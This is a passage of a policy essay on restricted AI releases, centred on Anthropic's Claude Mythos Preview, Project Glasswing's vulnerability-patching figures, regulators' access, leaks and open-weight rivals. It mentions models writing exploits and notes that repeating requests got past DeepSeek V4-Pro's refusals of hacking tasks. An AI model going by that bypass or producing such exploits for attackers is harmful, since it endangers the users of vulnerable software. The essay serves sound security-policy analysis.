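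This response came despite restricted access to GPT-3. Academics who had used the model found the bias, and lobbyists took the finding to legislators who were already considering a bill. School districts have few people employed to follow AI research. Banks's admission that ChatGPT caught New York's schools off guard suggests that they had prepared little in the more than two years since GPT-3's release.

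### Why ChatGPT drew a wider response

Institutions responded when they did largely because ChatGPT was so visible. GPT-3's API had been open for a year before ChatGPT's release, but none of the schools, journals and websites in the table seems to have thought a rule necessary. The Garante's objection about training data would also have applied to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on text from the web too, but the authority intervened only after ChatGPT had been in the news for months.

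Press coverage alone does not seem to be enough to make institutions respond, since GPT-2 also received plenty of it. In 2022, people who read about ChatGPT could also try it themselves, and so could their students and employees.

ChatGPT was also free and easier to use than GPT-3, so Stack Overflow's users could post thousands of plausible answers in five days. The moderators were responding to those posts, and would have had little reason to act if they had only heard that a model could write such answers. The Garante acted after a breach that affected actual users. Many institutions may therefore act more in response to visible harm than to visible capability. If so, a restricted model that does little harm will also prompt less preparation, unless the developer's warning is specific enough to substitute for experience of the harm.

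The European Parliament's committees voted 162 days after ChatGPT's release, whereas France's proposal came 701 days after OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API. This difference is only limited evidence that visibility made the EU respond faster, because the committees had the earlier drafts to work from, and Axel Voss, a member of Parliament, had suggested rules for general-purpose systems before ChatGPT existed. Gstrein and colleagues write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators and started a debate about whether such systems needed specific laws. ChatGPT probably influenced what the Act required of these models more than it influenced the Act's timing.

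## How institutions used a restricted release: Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The model was very good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that let an attacker break in) and writing exploits (programs that use those flaws). Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could repair important software before other companies built something similar. This is the fullest test so far of whether restricting a model gives institutions time they can use.

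Anthropic named the programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing*, lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Over 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that work on open-source security.

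All the launch partners are American, and only one is a bank. Most of the world's regulators, central banks and cybersecurity agencies had to rely on what Anthropic published or told them. The release therefore allows a comparison between institutions with and without access, but the comparison is imperfect because the partners are mostly large technology companies.

### Companies that repaired their own software

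Mozilla, which had access to Mythos Preview and owned the code of the Firefox browser, had the clearest success. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update of 22 May, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model. Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Its engineers could check a suspected flaw, choose a repair and put it in the next version without waiting for anyone outside Mozilla.

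Within 45 days of the announcement, Anthropic's partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, the top two of four severity grades. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those two grades. Palo Alto Networks included over five times its usual number of patches (updates that fix flaws) in its latest release. Microsoft expected its batches of patches to keep growing for some time.

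Most of these figures come from companies describing their own work and were relayed by Anthropic, which sells the model. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand flaws its partners had fixed. But Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access, based on the flaws they disclosed, is consistent with these figures. The security company Brinqa also reports that Oracle later shipped the largest quarterly update in its history and that Adobe began releasing patches twice a month.

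Companies could sometimes patch faster without Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes using models that any business can buy. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to businesses fixing their own code. This suggests that having staff who can fix the code matters at least as much as having the strongest model.

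### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Much of the internet runs on such software, and its maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic could not repair the flaws it found, and the number of flaws fell sharply at each step from discovery to repair.

| Step | Flaws by 22 May |
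|---|---|
| Model suspects a flaw of any severity | 23,019 |
| Model rates it high or critical | 6,202 |
| Reviewers have checked it | 1,752 |
| Reviewers find it valid | 1,587 |
| Reviewers confirm it as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Maintainers have a report of a high or critical flaw | 530 |
| Maintainers have patched it | 75 |

The first drop, from 23,019 to 6,202, only excludes flaws that the model rated as less serious. The second drop reflects a review backlog, since reviewers had not yet reached 4,450 of the 6,202 by 22 May. Anthropic checked a few findings itself and sent others to six independent security firms, which had to reproduce each problem and rate its severity again.

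False alarms account for little of the decline. Reviewers rejected 165 of the 1,752 findings they checked and judged another 493 to be real but less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic calculated that, if the unchecked findings were confirmed at the same rate, the scan had already found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws.

One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that forged the certificates websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked genuine. Maintainers have since patched the flaw.

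Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic or a reviewer checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for this step in May. Anthropic had also sent 1,129 unreviewed findings to maintainers who preferred to receive them that way. The 530 in the table includes 175 of these that the model rated high or critical, so that row is not simply a subset of the one above.

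To patch a flaw, maintainers have to understand it, change the code without breaking anything else, and release a new version. They were already receiving many poor bug reports written by AI. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic says that a high or critical flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only the flaws that maintainers have already patched, which are 75 of the 530 reported, and the easy ones tend to come first. The average would rise, perhaps by a lot, as maintainers fixed the other 455.

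Anthropic follows the software industry's 90-day convention for publishing vulnerabilities. If a patch comes earlier, Anthropic usually publishes the vulnerability about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, notes that Anthropic's policy also allows 14-day extensions and broader exceptions. The deadline pressures maintainers to finish a repair, but the delay prevents outsiders from checking most findings for months.

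Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were still early in their 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and its reports were adding to the work of people who were already overloaded.

### Later counts and disputes about the data

Later figures allow a test of the first of these reasons. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the company's totals for flaws of every severity on 22 May. Anthropic (2026) gives the equivalent totals for 2 November, day 209. The November totals also include flaws found by other Claude models.

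| Flaws of any severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers released over 500 more patches in 164 days, and the share of reports with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%. But the number of reports without one almost tripled, because reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by only about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog even if no new reports came in, though they may reasonably decide never to fix some of the minor flaws.

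The 90 days for everything reported by 22 May ended in August. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that first batch, they would cover only about 39% of its 1,596 reports. The real share may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some patches. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the company has since withdrawn some findings and stopped counting many duplicates. Still, maintainers' lack of time seems to have been a bigger problem than the early date of the first count.

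Review also remained slow. By November, the security firms had checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them as real, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers after this review. Another 3,225 had gone to maintainers directly, without an independent check. Some of the confirmed flaws were duplicates or problems that a maintainer would choose not to fix, so the backlog was smaller than the difference between the number confirmed and the number reported after review.

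The security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the May update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", objected that almost none of the dangerous flaws had a patch, and thought there was "something fishy" about the data. He complained that Anthropic withheld details and asked people to trust it. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A commenter replied that, without the missing data, Schneier couldn't establish his own claim either.

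Withholding details of an unpatched flaw is ordinary practice, and publishing them would have helped attackers. As a partial substitute, Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding in a public ledger. The hash is a short code calculated from the full description. When the details come out, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic has not altered the description. A matching code does not show that the flaw is real or serious, so the ledger answers only part of Schneier's complaint.

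Nearly five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck compared the ledger with Anthropic's other figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard gave 421. Eighteen of the published flaws had a patch before Anthropic reported them. This problem is likely to grow while findings wait in a queue.

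Claude and the maintainers also disagreed about severity. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. These flaws are not a random sample, because only some maintainers publish a rating. But the difference is large enough to make Claude's count of 6,202 serious flaws a poor measure of danger. Reviewers' and maintainers' counts are more useful. Garrity also cites curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose developers received five findings and confirmed one as a vulnerability.

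None of these counts measures how many users installed a patch, and models like Mythos leave users less time to install one. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows vulnerability, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Attacks don't seem to have surged so far. Brinqa's monthly review for September found that a record number of flaws were discovered but exploitation stayed flat.

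### Financial authorities

On 7 April, the day the model was announced, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the chief executives of five of the country's largest banks and briefed them on it, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that banks feared an outage that would stop them sending money.

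GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes the Fed's vice chair Michelle Bowman as calling such discussions "extremely beneficial" to protecting the banking system. Bowman also said that banks of all sizes were worried about access to Mythos. A bank with access can start finding flaws with the model, rather than only hearing in a briefing that it should look for them. JPMorganChase had access from the start, while most small banks did not.

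CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Fed also went at least three months without access to the model. On 15 July, day 99, Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that he was still seeking access for the Fed and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access", he said. When CNBC published its report on 21 July, it could not establish whether the Fed had obtained the model.

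The Fed helped warn the banks and runs payment systems they depend on, but it could not use the model to check its own software. This looks like a serious failure of coordination. Daniel Newman, who heads the research firm Futurum, told CNBC he was surprised that the Fed was not among the first to evaluate the model.

But the Fed could have done much without Mythos. Anthropic's May update said that generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. It also recommended familiar precautions, such as testing and installing patches faster, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping detailed logs. The Fed declined to comment to CNBC, so it is not clear which of these precautions it adopted during those three months. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle,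 2026) reports that by mid-November the Fed's staff were planning for a range of AI outcomes, including attacks on critical infrastructure.

On 29 April, day 22, Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), emailed the executives responsible for technology, security and risk at banks and insurers. OSFI warned that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation" and listed practices that could help institutions find and fix problems faster. Reuters obtained the email through a freedom-of-information request, and *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it.

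OSFI blacked out parts of the email before releasing it, so its exact recommendations are still partly secret. How the banks responded is also unknown. Still, the email shows that a regulator can issue specific instructions within about three weeks of being notified of a capability. A regulator can advise banks to repair flaws faster without having run the model itself.

German authorities started quickly too. Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) reports that by 16 April, day nine, Germany's banking association was consulting its members' security experts and the finance ministry. On 29 April, Michael Theurer, chief supervisor at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, urged EU authorities to seek access for European banks (Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026). Only some US banks had access at that point.

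### Britain's early tests and the EU's long wait

Britain's AI Security Institute published the results of its own tests of Mythos Preview, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on 13 April, six days after the announcement. The model solved 73% of expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model had completed any of these exercises before April 2025.

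The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. This is independent evidence against Schneier's view that Mythos was nothing special, although carrying out an attack is a different task from finding unknown flaws in source code.

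These simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who can log in, and keep logs, which any organisation could do without access to the model.

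Few of the EU's cybersecurity agencies could make a comparable assessment. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that April. Only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model.

Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president, said on 11 April that her agency had learned from Mythos's developers how the model worked but had not been able to test it, according to dpa's *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). Based on these conversations, she predicted "upheavals" in how organisations deal with vulnerabilities, as heise's *Anthropic AI Mythos* reports, though the agency could not check Anthropic's account for itself.

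The Decoder attributes much of the difference to staffing. The British institute had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and could pay above standard government rates. It had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. The EU's AI Office had over 125 staff, but rigid pay and slow procedures had made it hard to recruit specialists. According to The Decoder, Anthropic already knew that the British institute could use the model well, and had no equivalent partner in Brussels.

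The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited 156 days for confirmed access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA to be given access. Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission that the agency could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Pisonero Hernández reports in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that talks then turned to how ENISA could use the model securely. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a successor to the preview (AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

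About two thirds of ENISA's wait therefore came after Anthropic had agreed in principle. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* mentions months of argument over the nature and scope of the access, and US export controls that interrupted it in June. So Anthropic's choice of partners explains only part of the delay.

By September, neither ENISA nor the British institute had the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's source. Five months is long enough for models' cyber abilities to double at the rate the British institute estimated in February, which was once every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend.

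ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much faster, within about a week of its release on 3 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes the contrast. The different release mode may not explain it, because since 2 August the Commission had also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable models and demand access to them. It has not said whether those powers, or pressure from Parliament, led Anthropic to give access.

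### How far institutions had got by June

In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. In a 3 June letter to Bessent, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited a prediction of 18 months. Anthropic released a model of this class to the public on 9 June, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview.

AWS (2026) described the new model, Claude Fable 5, as the first generally available model with Mythos-level capabilities. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept for organisations that already had access to the preview, but the two had different safeguards. Axios reports that Fable 5 automatically passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

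The response window therefore closed on day 63 for writing, research and ordinary programming. Anthropic's own releases left it open for finding and exploiting flaws, provided that people could not get around the safeguards. The next section considers whether rival models or unauthorised access closed it sooner.

Defenders without vetted access gained less from Fable 5 than the phrase "Mythos-level" suggests. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was deliberately cautious at launch, so the model might also hand some legitimate security work to Opus 4.8. A bank's security team could buy Fable 5 and still not get the help JPMorganChase had been getting since April.

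| Institution | First recorded step | Position on 9 June | Slowest stage on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 271 fixes by day 45 | Fixes made for Firefox 150 | No long delay |
| Open-source maintainers | 75 serious flaws patched by day 45 | Hundreds of serious flaws still without a patch at the last count | Implementation |
| Federal Reserve | Warned banks on day 0 | No access | Access |
| OSFI | Warned banks and insurers on day 22 | Banks' follow-up not public | Implementation, which depended on the banks |
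| UK AI Security Institute | Published tests on day 6 | First assessment and advice complete | Implementation, which depended on others |
| BSI | In talks by day 4 | No test access reported | Access |
| ENISA | Offer of access around day 54 | Negotiating terms | Access |

Software makers with their own engineers made good use of the restricted period. Open-source maintainers had more reports of flaws than they could handle, and their slowest stage was implementation. Reports were arriving several times faster than patches, so a longer delay before Fable 5 would not have solved the problem by itself. More paid staff, or reports that came with tested repairs, would probably have helped more.

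The $100 million in credits may help somewhat here, because the model can write patches as well as find flaws. In June, Anthropic said that many partners were using it for both, and that its own support would shift from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them. It had also begun working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process reports. But someone who understands the software still has to approve each change, and only $4 million of Anthropic's original commitment went to open-source security groups as donations.

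Getting access was the slowest stage for the Fed and ENISA, and probably for the BSI. Anyone could try ChatGPT on the first day, but many institutions took months or years to act on it. With Mythos, officials quickly decided they had a problem. Bessent and Powell called in the banks at once, and OSFI issued its warning within a month, whereas no regulator in the ChatGPT cases acted before day 120. Anthropic's warning was specific, came with evidence, and concerned a kind of harm that banks already employed people to prevent.

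### Who should have chosen the partners

Anthropic's case for narrow access is that the same skill serves attackers and defenders. A request to find a software flaw looks much the same whoever sends it. In its May update, Anthropic said that no company had strong enough safeguards to release such a model safely, and that releasing one without them would make it far cheaper for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Giving more organisations access also creates more accounts that someone could steal or share.

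A small group can protect many other people if its members are well chosen. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the criteria for choosing the roughly 150 organisations added on 2 June. A successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. When a partner repairs software that thousands of other companies use, those companies benefit without needing access to the model.

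The June expansion partly answered the criticism that the programme served only American technology firms. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes a list of countries that includes Germany, France, Canada, India and Japan. But Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check which hospitals, banks or utilities the programme had left out.

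Only about 200 organisations had Mythos, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Those with access that write widely used software could also protect the organisations that use it, but a bank's internal programs have no outside maintainer to do this. JPMorganChase could use the model to search its internal systems, while a competitor without access had to rely on weaker tools.

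Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, argued on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have access to the model to "avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). He also wanted to prevent misuse. These aims conflict to some extent, because giving every bank access would include many with weak security.

Others objected to a company making the decision. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told POLITICO he was deeply concerned that technology companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who advised the Commission on its AI code of practice, also worried about private control and called for agreed rules on disclosure and oversight.

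In the United States, it is less clear that Anthropic alone decided who got access. It was already discussing the model with US agencies in April, and Warsh told the Senate that he had pressed his case with "authorities across the government". If the government had a say in who got access, its involvement did not ensure that the country's central bank was included. A better process would need someone with the authority to ask which important institutions were missing, and a quick way to add them.

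Anthropic's decision to restrict the model is easier to defend than how it chose its partners. Limiting access gave companies such as Mozilla time to make repairs, and the BSI and the Fed would probably not have been safer if criminals had received the model on the same day. But giving central banks and national cybersecurity agencies a few more carefully secured accounts would have added little risk compared with the 150 organisations that Anthropic admitted in June. The Commission and ENISA are preparing a secure platform for testing advanced models, due by the end of 2026. With it, the EU might not have to spend another summer negotiating how to run such a model safely.

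## What ends a restricted period early

Leaks, rival models, open weights and early disclosure can all end or shorten a restricted period, sometimes within days. Anthropic chose when to offer the public a model like Claude Mythos Preview, but it had no control over when attackers would get something similar from elsewhere.

| Event | Example | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked weights | Stable Diffusion, 2022 | 12 days after hosted access began |
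| Leaked weights | LLaMA, 2023 | 7 days after Meta announced it |
| Rival model | GPT-5.5, 2026 | 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview |
| Open weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | 64 days after a public closed model reached the same general score |
| Early disclosure | Two PHP flaws, 2026 | Word got out two days before the planned fix |

### Leaked weights and unauthorised use

Stability AI planned a staged release for Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text. It first ran the model on its own servers and meant to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to Solaiman. Solaiman notes that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks at least.

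Meta's restricted release of the language model LLaMA lasted about a week before the weights leaked. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. A week later, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

Approving each applicant does little to prevent a leak, because one careless recipient is enough to cause it. If 500 researchers have the file and each has a one in 1,000 chance of passing it on in a given week, the chance that at least one does so that week is about 39%.

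LLaMA leaked seven days after its restricted release, but institutions probably lost less time to respond than this short period implies. The model's abilities were close to those of GPT-3, which anyone in a supported country could already use through an open API. The leak let people run and retrain such a model without a provider monitoring them, so it mattered mainly for uses that OpenAI would have blocked.

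Unapproved people can gain access to a model even when its weights stay on the developer's servers, as outsiders reportedly did with Mythos Preview in 2026. On a strict reading, the response window closes as soon as this happens, but the restriction can still protect institutions from everyone else, because the developer can cut off intruders once it notices them and they have no copy of the model to pass on.

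### Rival models

OpenAI had comparable models within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. On 14 April 2026, seven days after the announcement, it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for security work, to defenders whose identity it had verified. On 23 April it released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT customers, with safeguards against hacking requests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing.

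If GPT-5.5 counts as an equivalent, the response window for finding and exploiting flaws closed on day 16 for anyone who could get around OpenAI's safeguards. That was 47 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. The window stayed open longer for everyone else because OpenAI limited its more permissive security models to approved users. Those models were still restricted in October, when *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) described Patch the Planet, a programme that gave open-source projects access to them.

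A company that withholds its model gains little time if others release equivalents, because the restricted period ends with the earliest release. Suppose four rivals each take 12 months on average to release an equivalent, at independent random times distributed as in Commey's model. The first release would then come after three months on average. A developer that withholds its model for a year would gain about three months of protection and could lose customers to its rivals for the other nine.

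This gives each company a reason to release early if it expects another to do so. It also means the terms of a rival's release matter as much as the date. If the rival vets its users, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4-Cyber, institutions keep most of the time they had to respond.

### How researchers measure the open-weight lag

Most estimates of how far open models trail closed ones compare dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the day an open model's weights came out and looks back for the first public closed model with an equal or higher score:

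lag = date the open weights came out − date a public closed model first scored as high

The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, the date of Raschka's comparison, was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before the comparison and 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Among earlier open models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind.

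Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. An open equivalent of a restricted model may therefore take longer to appear than these figures suggest, since vetted partners started using the restricted model before the public had anything similar.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with about three in an October 2025 estimate. The difference in scores was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

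Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) relies on data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in terms of how long a person would need. The leading closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the leading open ones, and their task length doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is the time closed models take to improve by that ratio:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

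| Estimate | Skill | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |

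### Why the lag differs by skill

Part of the variation comes from the tests. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score without making it equally good at new problems. An institution planning its defences should therefore give more weight to private tests.

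Some skills also require a model to follow a plan for longer. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated 32-step network attack that AISI also used for Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network comparison weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

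Training methods may matter too. The British and American testing institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws from the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. K3 beat GLM-5.2 but scored far below the leading US models, which averaged 76.2%. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's output, may explain the gap. One plausible reason is that closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a rival with less of that material to copy.

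However, open models do not always lag more on hacking than on other skills. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On those tests, it lagged about two months less on cyber tasks than it did overall.

If open models take four to seven months to match Mythos Preview, as AISI's range would suggest, an equivalent should appear between early August and early November 2026. But AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that closed models made in April. The window could plausibly end in the autumn of 2026, but the lag alone cannot show that it did.

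When an open equivalent arrives, its safeguards are unlikely to help much. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusals. One run of the simulated network attack also cost only about $1.19 with V4-Pro at DeepSeek's advertised prices, compared with $85 for either Opus model.

Defenders can also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The risk researcher Henry Papadatos replies that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. His reply fits the slow responses in earlier cases, though Delangue's argument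 is stronger for organisations that no closed developer would admit to a restricted programme.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before it published the weights. The company had not intended to teach the model to hack. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, where the model was rewarded for completing tasks. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

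It then compared the released model with a version trained without those cuts. Each model received a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the software's source code and a compiled copy. A model succeeded if it made the software run code of the model's choosing within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
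| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports these scores from Moonshot's own test. The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but they removed only 9.5 points from what would have been a 57.2-point gain over K3. About five sixths of the gain remained in the model, which anyone can download.

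General skill at programming probably accounts for much of that. Someone who can read a large program, find out why it crashes and test a change already has most of the skills needed to write an exploit. A developer that wanted to remove the model's remaining ability to write exploits might have to make it worse at the work customers pay for. K3.1 Pro still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of programming agents, so Moonshot seems to have sacrificed little programming ability.

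Moonshot defends the release by saying that it does not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The cuts did make a difference by this standard, since K3.1 Pro scored below V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, and would have beaten it without them. But the difference between 81% and 85.7% matters little to a hospital with unpatched software.

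### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Restricting a model does not keep discoveries made with it secret. In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used Patch the Planet to find two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) dates the report of the flaws to 27 August. The PHP team and the companies involved agreed to keep the flaws secret until a fix was ready, and planned to publish the fix on 22 October. News of the flaws got out on 20 October, 54 days after the report.

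At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' official identification numbers began to circulate online, with the wrong severity score but no technical details. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Calif deleted the video, but copies had already spread. The PHP team moved the release of the fix forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, 23 hours after the first leak. It could not release the fix at once because the groups that package PHP for different operating systems were still preparing their versions.

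Website owners had to act before they had a fix. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider taking their applications off the public internet. Krazit reports that many sites went offline as a precaution before the patches came out. An organisation can restrict its own website within hours and reverse the decision the next day, so going offline was a sensible response to an uncertain warning, even if some sites turned out not to need it.

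Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the public leak. Someone may have passed on the secret privately, or an attacker may have found a flaw independently. In either case, the defenders had less time than they had planned.

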